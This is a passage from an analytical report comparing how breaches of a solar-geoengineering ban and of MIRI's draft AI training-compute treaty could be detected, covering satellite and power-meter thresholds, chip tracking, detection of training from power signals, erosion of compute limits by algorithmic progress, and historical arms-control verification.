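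At 1,000 H100-equivalents the mismatch disappears, because the operator can use air-cooled chillers, the long metal boxes also found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container, cooled by a type of air conditioning that 43% of American commercial buildings have. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but the pictures still show only the outside of the building.

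Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10-megawatt threshold from a single test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Since the sample seems to have included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the real threshold could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that no public study reflects.

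Clymer's 10-megawatt line may also be too optimistic, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. Epoch AI told 404 Media that there are many data centres below 100 megawatts, which are less likely to attract reports than the biggest ones but could add up to a lot of computing. Nobody is trying to hide these sites, and they can be up to ten times larger than Clymer's line. A government with enough analysts could search more thoroughly than Epoch AI does. A careful search might find sites as small as 10 megawatts, but no public effort has come near that for the whole world.

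Electricity records have a different weakness, in that many innocent customers use similar amounts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and say it is probably too low. A verifier would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals, as well as 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. With a threshold of 1 megawatt, the number of data centres rises to between 1,325 and 30,000. A load of 100 kilowatts is typical of a mid-sized business, and the United States alone has millions of those.

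Two other methods help less with the search. The heavy traffic between chips during training stays on the site's internal network, so communications intelligence collected outside would pick up little of it. Sensors that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the building. Koopmanschap and Barten consider them useful for confirming a suspicion but not for finding a site.

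But if someone tries to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undeclared sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end of this range would be difficult to hide.

This brings them close to Scher and Thiergart, who seem more pessimistic at first. Scher and Thiergart think a search for buildings may work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips matter, a threshold five times as high as 10,000. But they assume the cheat is a well-resourced state willing to spend billions of dollars. They estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and that 100,000 draw about 130 megawatts. They consider the smaller figure too low to reveal a secret site. They also doubt that satellites could distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind, and when they wrote, more than 80% of the electricity that data centres used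 went to work other than AI.

Baker and colleagues describe six main ways to verify an agreement, most of which need devices or people at the site. They list satellite images and open-source information among the less robust supplements. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers should track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Tracking chips would require the monitored party to accept registers and inspections.

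### Chips without a known owner

A verifier could also subtract the chips whose locations are known from the world total. Epoch AI, whose estimates Koopmanschap and Barten use, puts that total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has identified the sites that house 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites. It can name the owners of 15.7 million, or 78%.

That leaves about 4.5 million chips. Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million of these to China without naming an owner, and the other 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of them, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

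They treat this as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden site. The limit matters more for small sites than for a single large one. A million H100s at one site would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and no one could overlook that. But a thousandth of the untraced chips would be enough for a run at the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is, let alone what it is doing.

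A verifier starting today would also have several times as many chips to find as when Scher and Thiergart suggested tracking them. The two researchers wrote in 2024 that there were probably a few million high-performance AI chips in the world.

### Two forbidden runs

How these thresholds relate to a limit on training compute is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that each H100 can perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, which is close to the 990 trillion implied by MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). In a real training run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so suppose also that they achieve 40% of this speed. Then a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, needs

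$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^{9}\ \text{chip-seconds}$$

or about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand chips would take 29 days, instead of the twelve they would need at full speed. A run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, in the range that outside analysts estimated for the largest runs of 2025, needs 500 times as much. The table shows how long each run would take at sites of different sizes, at 1.3 kilowatts a chip.

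| H100s | Power | Time for $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time for $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 290 days | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 145 days |

The bigger run is practical only at a very large site. With 100,000 chips it takes about five months and 130 megawatts, and the chips alone cost about 3 billion dollars. Outsiders would very probably notice the site, because they would see the cooling equipment and probably the earlier construction, and the chips would be a visible share of the world's supply. They still wouldn't know whether the site was training a forbidden model.

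The smaller run takes a thousand chips, which cost about 30 million dollars and draw 1.3 megawatts, as much as a large hospital. The site would not look unusual in satellite images. Clymer's program missed a data centre more than twice as powerful. The utility would have a record of the load, but it would also have records of thousands like it. Outsiders would probably not notice the run unless somebody told them, and it would be over in a month. It is also smaller than the runs Baker and colleagues studied, which use thousands of chips for several months.

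Outsiders can roughly estimate how many chips a site has, but not how long the chips run, so they can tell almost nothing about the size of a training run. Verifiers who find an undeclared site would therefore have to assume the worst about its past use.

The same reasoning gives a rough detection threshold in FLOP. Suppose that satellites reliably reveal undeclared sites of 10,000 H100s or more. In a year, 10,000 H100s at 40% of full speed could perform

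$$10^{4} \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (3.15 \times 10^{7}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A site slightly too small to be found could do nearly as much training. The detection threshold is an inference from Koopmanschap and Barten's line and the assumptions above, and could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the smallest breach that matters is $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the threshold is low enough, though not by much. If it is $10^{24}$ FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, the threshold is more than a hundred times too high. Spreading training over several small sites weakens detection further. By contrast, satellites could probably detect an SAI programme large enough to change the climate.

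The threshold will also get worse, because the signs depend on power and chips do more work per watt every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. Consistent with this, Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts to 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, which would cut the power for each H100-equivalent from 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. With the 2028 mix of chips, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw only 4.4 megawatts, below the size at which Clymer's program was reliable. Ten megawatts would supply about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 8,000.

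Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. If both trends hold, a 10-megawatt site will be able to train models each year that would have needed almost five times as much computing power the year before. The pace could differ a lot, but neither trend is likely to reverse.

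### Detecting undeclared use of a known site

When outsiders already know about a site, its size hardly helps them detect a forbidden run there. The table shows that 100,000 H100s could complete a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in seven hours. The Omaha site, at the capacity Epoch AI estimates, would need about three and a half hours. The run would not change the building or its cooling, and the electricity bill would be much the same. To detect the run, someone would need to know what the chips were doing at the time.

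Training produces a recognizable pattern in a site's power use, but the pattern is visible only in measurements taken at or inside the site. All the chips in a large run work in step, calculating at high power and then exchanging results at lower power. Each round takes about a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls at regular intervals. Serving users doesn't produce this pattern, because requests arrive and finish continually and the system regroups them at every step.

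Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on the site's supply could pick up this rhythm. The rhythm drifts because every round has to wait for the slowest chip, and an overheated chip or a congested cable can slow the run for seconds to hours. A test that looks for a peak at one frequency loses the signal when the frequency moves. The researchers instead used a method from gravitational-wave searches and sonar tracking of engine noise, which finds the most likely path of a changing frequency through the data.

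They had no power data from a large working site, so they simulated one, with a main job that was either training or serving users and eight small training jobs in the background. When the operator did not try to disguise the run, a five-minute recording was enough to detect at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings from sites that were serving users. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, but most electricity records are far less frequent. They usually cover a quarter of an hour or more at a time, which would average out the rhythm.

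With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. The researchers also tested a whole day's readings together, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A verifier who ran that test daily at 500 honest sites would still get a false alarm every other day on average, and would need some other way to resolve it. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also trigger the method. In the simulation, the main job takes 90% of the power used for AI, so the 96% applies to a site devoted mostly to training. A verifier can't infer from it how small a run the meter could detect at a site that is mainly doing something else.

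Measurements closer to the chips have so far given better evidence, since they come from real hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a slightly newer chip than the H100, and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power draw when the chip updated the weights, because the speed of that step depends mostly on the memory.

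The training in these recordings was all fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model, and ran on one chip. The team expects the method to work on other chips but hasn't shown it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the readings that chips report about themselves, such as power and memory use, to train a classifier on more than 1,400 labelled records. Kimpson and colleagues quote its accuracy as 98.2%. But those readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a verifier would have to trust the operator or secure the chip.

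These results suggest that detecting undeclared use is a solvable problem for someone with access, but they don't help an outsider. The probe has to be inside the server, and even the site-wide meter has to be on the supply cable, in a country whose government might be breaking the agreement. Kimpson and colleagues describe their meter as "outside the operator's control", but that government could still reach it. Without such access, outsiders have essentially no way to detect undeclared use at any scale, except through spies or informants.

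*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction these instruments measure, between training and inference, may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as models gain more of their ability from the computing they do while answering and as fine-tuning becomes more powerful. The two already overlap when developers train a model by rewarding it for solving problems. The chips spend much of their time running the model to produce attempts, which is inference, and only occasionally update the weights. Neither Kimpson and colleagues nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested this kind of training, so it isn't clear how much of it their instruments would recognise.

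## How much small-scale activity would each rule tolerate?

Outsiders would probably miss a few hundred kilograms of sulphur dioxide (SO2) in the stratosphere, or a thousand chips training a model in an ordinary-looking building. A rule can permit activity that they would miss, as long as it is too small to do the harm the rule exists to prevent.

Governments have other reasons to leave small activity alone. Some of it is useful, such as research on how sulphate droplets form, or a hospital training a model to read X-rays. Some is harmless, and inspecting it would leave less time for other work. Some is too hard to detect, so a ban would restrict only people who would have obeyed it anyway. The last reason is a problem when the activity is also dangerous. The 1963 test ban treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because, as Scher and colleagues note, they were difficult to detect. The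 nuclear powers used them to develop warheads for about three more decades.

### How nuclear inspectors choose the number

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to solve this problem for nuclear material. It checks that countries do not divert material from power stations and laboratories into bombs. It can't account for every gram, so it uses a threshold called a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in processing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

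The IAEA pairs this quantity with a deadline for detection, called the timeliness goal. The agency estimates that a state would need one to three weeks to turn pure plutonium compounds into bomb parts, one to three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and three to twelve months for the low-enriched uranium in ordinary reactor fuel. Inspectors aim to notice a missing significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is longer than the one to three weeks a state would need, presumably because inspectors can't check every plutonium store every week.

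In the notation of the lake example, the IAEA first fixes the significant violation $V$ and the time $T$, then designs inspections to bring the detection threshold $D(T)$ below $V$. Measurement alone is not always enough. A large reprocessing plant can separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and if its measurements are accurate only to 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. The agency responded by adding cameras, seals and more inspectors, rather than by raising the significant quantity to an amount it could measure.

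The exemption limit for small users is separate and much lower. Under the standard agreement, a state can ask the IAEA to exempt up to 1 kg of plutonium and highly enriched uranium in total.

Critics have long thought 8 kg too generous, and the US Department of Energy has said that 4 kg of plutonium could be enough for a bomb. But after half a century the two sides' figures are still within a factor of ten of each other, because the amount of plutonium needed for an explosion depends on physics and on bomb design, which improves fairly slowly. An SAI ban could use this method with few changes, but it would be hard to apply to a limit on AI training because nobody knows the equivalent of the 8 kg.

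### What an SAI ban could let through

The 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity exempts small-scale studies in a controlled setting, but it gives no numerical limit and doesn't define "small" or "controlled". The need for specific data must justify the studies, their environmental effects must be thoroughly assessed beforehand, and they must respect the convention's rule against damaging other countries' environments. A laboratory is clearly a controlled setting, but the open stratosphere arguably isn't, and on that reading the exemption covers no outdoor release of any size.

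The American state bans avoid the problem by applying to any quantity. Tennessee's law forbids releasing any substance into the air "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". Releasing a kilogram of SO2 from a balloon to cool the planet is therefore illegal, but the law doesn't cover the much larger amount that airliners emit over the state. A court can establish purpose from testimony and emails, but not from satellite data.

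Legal Planet's *The Politics of Geoengineering Are Getting Stranger* points out that wording like this also outlaws cloud seeding, which farmers in the dry western states want and some of those states pay for. Legislators there had begun to narrow their bills to cover only materials that reflect sunlight.

People have released very little SO2 so far. Make Sunsets, the start-up whose balloons led Mexico to announce a ban, puts about 1.7 kg in each balloon, according to Chalmin (2026), *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, an update for a website that campaigns against the technology. The company claimed more than 200 launches by November 2025. Two hundred full balloons would carry about 340 kg, but Legal Planet says some carried only a few hundred grams. A breach of an SAI ban starts to matter for the climate at around a million tonnes a year, about three million times as much.

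Make Sunsets lets other companies use its patented balloon system for free if they release less than a tonne of SO2 a year, and requires a licence above that. This threshold is commercial and has nothing to do with safety.

The Harvard experiment, SCoPEx, was about as small. Its published plan was to release between 100 grams and 2 kg of calcium carbonate from a balloon and then steer the balloon back through the plume to take measurements. After years of protests, Harvard cancelled it in 2024 without releasing anything.

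Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company that raised $60 million in October 2025, is more ambitious. Chalmin reports that it planned to begin releasing its own reflective particles from aircraft at about 18 kilometres in 2026, but gives no quantity for the trials and says the company had not disclosed their location. If these particles aren't sulphate, a limit in tonnes of SO2 would not apply to them. A treaty would have to limit the tonnes of any reflective material or, better, the amount of sunlight it reflects.

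Scientists want to release much more material than one balloon holds. Reflective proposes releases of 10 tonnes of SO2 each, less than 2% of what the world's aircraft emit in a day. It calculates that each release would change the temperature by no more than a hundred-thousandth of a degree and would have 1/30,000 of the effect on ozone that the eruption of La Soufrière had. According to Reflective's *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty in SAI*, researchers would follow each plume for weeks to about a month to learn what determines the size of the droplets.

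That experiment could not show how droplets behave as they spread across a hemisphere and start to fall out. Reflective therefore proposes a second experiment, releasing about 25,000 tonnes over a single season, because a smaller amount would become indistinguishable from the natural background as it thinned. Nobody has yet established the smallest release that would be scientifically worthwhile, and a British government agency is paying researchers at Cornell University to work that out by mid-2027.

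So "small" can mean 2 kg or 25,000 tonnes, depending on the speaker. *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments* (Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues, *Earth's Future*, 2026) offers a more specific classification. According to a summary in Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026), it sorts plausible experiments into near, intermediate and distant phases, each with its own scientific aims, scale and governance problems, and finds that some fall into grey areas of European law. The same researchers also reviewed past experiments against six criteria, including whether outsiders could monitor the experiment and whether its effects were reversible. A treaty could use both tests, which favour short releases of sulphur because it falls out by itself within a year or two.

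A ban that aimed only to protect the climate would leave plenty of room for research. For example, it could allow each country 100 tonnes of SO2 a year, enough for ten of Reflective's smaller releases. If 200 countries used their whole allowance, the total would be 20,000 tonnes a year, or 2% of the significant violation.

The 25,000-tonne experiment would be too large, and it should probably need approval even if it is harmless. Over a 90-day season it would release about 280 tonnes of SO2 a day. The aircraft fleet that Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner described in 2018 would carry about 270 tonnes of sulphur a day in its first year, which would produce about 550 tonnes of SO2 when burned, only about twice the experiment's output. Satellite measurements could hardly distinguish the experiment from the opening months of a real programme. The two could be told apart only if the experiment had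 a declared end date and its flights stopped on that date.

Supporters of a non-use agreement would reject the allowance because they worry that even small tests produce aircraft, expertise and companies with something to sell. Chalmin notes that Stardust intends to pursue government contracts for deployment. If supporters are right about where tests lead, the sensible legal limit is zero, but that limit is impossible to enforce with any satellite now in orbit.

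### What MIRI's draft would permit

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much more precise. Apart from its ban on training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, it sets three lower limits:

- Anyone may train a model with up to $10^{22}$ FLOP without telling anybody. Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, the developer has to report the run in advance, submit the code and data for review, use only approved techniques, and obtain written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
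- Nobody may put more than $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training into a model that existed before the agreement.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

They chose $10^{24}$ because it lies slightly below the $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. They expected anything smaller to be safe with the algorithms of that time, and they wanted some margin for better algorithms. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

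The $10^{23}$ line addresses models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they might be able to stop anyone from substantially improving them.

Hobbyists would not reach $10^{22}$ FLOP by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. Inspectors monitoring the medium-sized runs above that threshold would also see how capable such models were becoming, and could lower the limits.

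The limit of 16 chips follows partly from the other limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. MIRI's team calculates that the chips would need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$. This assumes that they spend half of the time on low-precision arithmetic, which doubles their speed. At the slower $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second per chip assumed above for a thousand-chip run, the times become 18 days and five years. At either speed, the owner of a legal cluster could hardly train a forbidden model from scratch.

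By the same calculation, sixteen chips would reach the $10^{23}$ line in about ten weeks on MIRI's assumptions and in six months on the slower ones. The owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore retrain an existing model beyond what the draft allows within a year. The draft's memory limit gives some protection. It restricts an unmonitored cluster to the 1,280 gigabytes that 16 H100s contain, and Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models take up around 1,000 gigabytes. Training needs a lot of memory besides the weights, so the largest models would be hard to retrain this way, though smaller ones would fit.

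Scher and colleagues also admit that they set the limit at 16 chips partly because a lower one would be harder to enforce, since hidden chips get harder to find as the permitted number shrinks. Like Koopmanschap and Barten, they begin to doubt that anyone could find a site with only about 1,000 chips. Their legal limit is far below anything they expect satellites to reveal, so enforcement would depend on sales records, police and informants. They say that all their numbers are guesses and that the chip limit might have to fall to eight.

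Small amounts also add up differently in the two cases. The 200 national sulphur allowances came to 2% of a harmful dose, but 63 legal clusters of 16 chips make about a thousand chips, which could perform $10^{24}$ FLOP in a month if somebody linked them. The draft would prohibit linking them for that purpose. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, still considers training spread over many small clusters one of the main ways to get round a compute limit, and notes that leading companies keep publishing better methods for it.

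Other thresholds are far higher. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above $10^{25}$ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at $10^{26}$. Both laws allow the training but require developers to assess and disclose risks. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, has proposed a ceiling on training, but at $10^{27}$ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's. The gap is wider for chips. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of $10^{20}$ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, compared with MIRI's threshold of 16. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest runs have probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, so Aguirre's ceiling would allow nearly all of today's models, while MIRI's would have stopped dozens that people already use.

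### How a compute limit loosens by itself

A limit in tonnes of SO2 stays meaningful over time because physics determines how much cooling each tonne produces. Engineers might raise this amount once, by a modest factor, with a better release point or a more reflective particle.

A compute limit weakens every year as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor $g$ a year, then

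$$V(t) = \frac{V_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

where $V_0$ is the compute that a dangerous model needs today. It fits under a legal limit $L$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(V_0/L)}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

Much depends on $g$, and several of the usual figures for it seem to come from one piece of research. In 2024 Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes $g$ about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The factor of three that Scher and colleagues use is this estimate rounded up, and the range of two to six in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appears to be the same estimate again, so their agreement adds no evidence. An earlier estimate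 for image classifiers does add some. The compute they needed halved every nine months, though the interval runs from 4 to 25 months.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different method. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests, and assumed that capability $C$ grows with the logarithm of training compute $F$:

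$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ is the gain from extra compute, and $b$ measures how good the developer's methods are. They estimated $k$ from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models within one generation differ mainly in size, and got 0.168 on average. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

$$g = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

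This is less reliable than it looks, because each Llama generation has only four models and small errors in $k$ produce large errors in $g$. The newest generation alone gives a factor of 20, which made the team suspicious, but they found no good reason to drop it. Their full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Barnett quotes published estimates from 3 to 60.

The table applies the formula to a model that needs $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP today, about as much as the largest runs of 2025. The last column gives the time until a site of 10,000 H100s, roughly the largest that satellites might miss, could train that model within a year.

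| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Years until the model fits under $10^{24}$ FLOP | Years until a hidden site could train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | Low end, 2024 study | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| 2.7 times | Central estimate, 2024 study | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| 6 times | Central estimate, Ho and colleagues | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| 20 times | Newest Llama models only | 2.1 | 0.4 |

A cap on compute might also slow some of the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains came from developers using more compute, because some methods help only at large scale. It attributes 88% of the improvement it could account for between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. But the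 figure is extrapolated from experiments and doesn't cover the newer methods of training models to reason.

Erosion could also be faster, because a cap would give developers a strong incentive to find ways to use less compute. They could train small models on the output of larger existing ones (distillation), which Ho and colleagues deliberately left out of their estimate. Barnett adds that AI systems able to do AI research would speed up the search and make restrictions on human researchers much less effective.

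Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the average rate. Verifiers would have little warning of another such advance.

A finished model can also improve without further training. Newer models do better on hard problems when they use more computation per answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a source of progress separate from bigger training runs. None of this computation counts towards a training limit. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on a few, so a copy could run in an unmonitored cluster. Using more computation per answer might take enough chips to require a large, monitored site, but nobody knows how many chips would make a permitted model dangerous.

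MIRI's draft treaty restricts research and also allows its numerical limits to be changed. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower a limit at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a research ban but doesn't settle what the ban would forbid, which is the hardest part of the legal limit to define. Limits on geoengineering and AI training can be set in tonnes and FLOP, but it is hard to say how much algorithm research is a small amount, since a few people with one good idea could matter more than a large laboratory.

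### The lines side by side

| Rule | Significant violation | Legal limit | Detection threshold today, without the watched party's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAI ban that protects the climate | About 1 million tonnes of SO2 a year | None written | Between about 1,200 and 2 million tonnes of SO2 a year |
| SAI ban that also covers tests | One outdoor release, even of 1 kg | Zero | As above |
| MIRI's draft limit on AI training | Unknown | $10^{24}$ FLOP; $10^{23}$ for retraining older models; reporting from $10^{22}$; 16 chips outside monitored sites | About $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP a year at an undeclared site; none at a known site |
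| Limit on AI runs as large as 2025's biggest | $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, falling each year | None agreed | As above |

The legal limits are the only firm entries, and they are firm only in that they have been written down. The zero for SAI tests follows directly from the non-use campaign's goal. MIRI gives exact figures, but they are guesses about where danger begins.

The million tonnes of SO2 is a calculated figure that could be wrong by a factor of two, and it depends on a political judgement that a tenth of a degree is too much. The detection range for SAI is wide because nobody has tested the rates between its two ends. The lower end is the rate of a simulated programme that was too small for today's satellites to detect. The upper end is the lowest rate that an existing type of instrument has detected in a simulation. Smith and colleagues conclude that outsiders would notice a programme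 long before it affected the climate, which would put the true detection threshold well below a million tonnes.

The detection threshold for AI could be off by a factor of three either way. The size of a significant violation is much more uncertain, since $10^{24}$ and $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP are both defensible and differ by a factor of 500. Satellites could just about support the rule for a year or so if the higher figure is right, but they are already inadequate if the lower one is.

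## What can states observe on their own?

A government that suspects another of cheating can look for evidence without asking to inspect. This became a formal part of arms control in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to check two nuclear treaties by "national technical means of verification". These means work fairly well for checking a ban on stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) but rather poorly for checking a limit on AI training.

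### The 1972 bargain

Soviet objections to foreign inspectors had long hindered arms control, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* recounts that researchers therefore worked on ways to check an agreement without entering the other side's territory. They could use satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and espionage. The treaties left "national technical means" undefined, so neither government had to discuss its spy satellites in public.

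One of the two, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited systems for shooting down incoming missiles. In Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972), each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" against them. This second promise did not require changes to existing construction practices, so a factory that already worked under a roof could continue to do so. A joint commission would discuss doubtful cases, including unintended interference.

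The negotiators also chose limits that a satellite could check. Each country could have up to 100 launchers at each of two sites, and could build new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outward. The companion agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit the number of warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that satellite images took the place of inspectors on the ground.

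The arrangement exposed at least one serious breach. In 1983 American satellites found a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking spacecraft, but admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

### Sampling the air in 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. Within days an American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska caught radioactive dust on a paper filter, and American and British flights collected more over the following weeks. Chemists could tell from the mixture of short-lived isotopes that the dust came from a recent nuclear explosion. President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

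The observers didn't need to know where the test site was or get permission to visit, because the wind carried the evidence out over the ocean. Some senior American officials still refused to believe it until they saw supporting intelligence, according to an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy.

The article argues that nothing like those filters will reveal the first superintelligent AI. Neither the United States nor a rival is likely to have good enough intelligence to tell when the other has built one, and people may accept only gradually that anyone has. Americans misjudged Soviet technology before the launch of Sputnik in 1957, and cheap, capable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek later took them by surprise.

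A limit on training compute would be easier to check than the arrival of superintelligence, but a training run doesn't leave any material that a filter could collect either. Outsiders could test a released model, but a government that had trained one in breach of a treaty would have good reason to keep it secret.

SAI resembles the 1949 case much more closely, because the forbidden substance has to go into air that soon passes over other countries. The evidence is less distinctive, however, because volcanoes regularly put SO2 into the stratosphere, while fresh bomb debris has no natural source. An observer who found sulphur there would first have to rule out an eruption, which is usually easy because an eruption that powerful is hard to miss.

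### Who watches the stratosphere

Most of the instruments that could detect SAI belong to civilian science agencies and weather services. The satellites that measure SO2 mainly monitor air pollution and volcanoes. Europe's Sentinel-5P, for example, scans nearly the whole planet every day, and anyone can download its data. Aviation authorities already receive automatic alerts about unusual SO2 clouds, because these can accompany volcanic ash that damages engines. Agencies are therefore already looking for large, unexplained releases, though not for the aircraft making them.

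Research institutes also measure the droplets from the ground with lidar. Some have done this since the 1970s, including one at Garmisch-Partenkirchen in Germany. A ground lidar measures the height of a layer accurately, but it needs a clear sky and covers only the air above the station.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has set up a network partly to detect SAI. NOAA's *The U.S. is building an early warning system to detect geoengineering* (2024), which reproduces a *New York Times* article, describes balloons that carry an instrument weighing less than 3 kilograms to a height of about 27 kilometres. The instrument draws in air, shines a laser through it, and uses the scattered light to measure the number and size of the particles. It would detect small amounts of aerosol that satellites can miss.

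In late 2024 NOAA was launching a balloon every few weeks from Boulder, Colorado, and less often from Alaska, Hawaii, New Zealand, Antarctica and the French island of Réunion. It had just made its first launch from Suriname and hoped to add Palau. Congress began funding the work in 2020, at less than $1 million a year. Troy Thornberry, the scientist in charge, didn't know of any other country with a similar programme.

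The network was not ready to be used for enforcement. NOAA first had to measure the normal amount of aerosol at each of seven sites, which it expected to take three to five years of regular launches. Even if all seven had started in 2025, this would take until at least 2028. It is unclear whether the network was still funded in 2026 or how many sites were launching regularly, and a programme that small could be cut without many people noticing.

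A balloon also samples only one narrow column of air. Seven sites launching every few weeks would miss most fresh plumes, so the network is better suited to detecting haze that has already spread. The instrument counts particles without identifying them, so NOAA would need to follow up an unusual reading by aircraft. NOAA has a detector that can measure SO2 at one part per trillion, and NASA has three WB-57 aircraft that can carry it above 18 kilometres. Thornberry estimated that his team could have the detector in the air within three weeks and that the flights would cost $1 million to $1.5 million.

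A little under half of the SO2 would remain after three weeks. By then the wind would have carried the plume far from where it started, so an aircraft could sample it without entering the suspect's airspace. Few countries have an aircraft that can do this.

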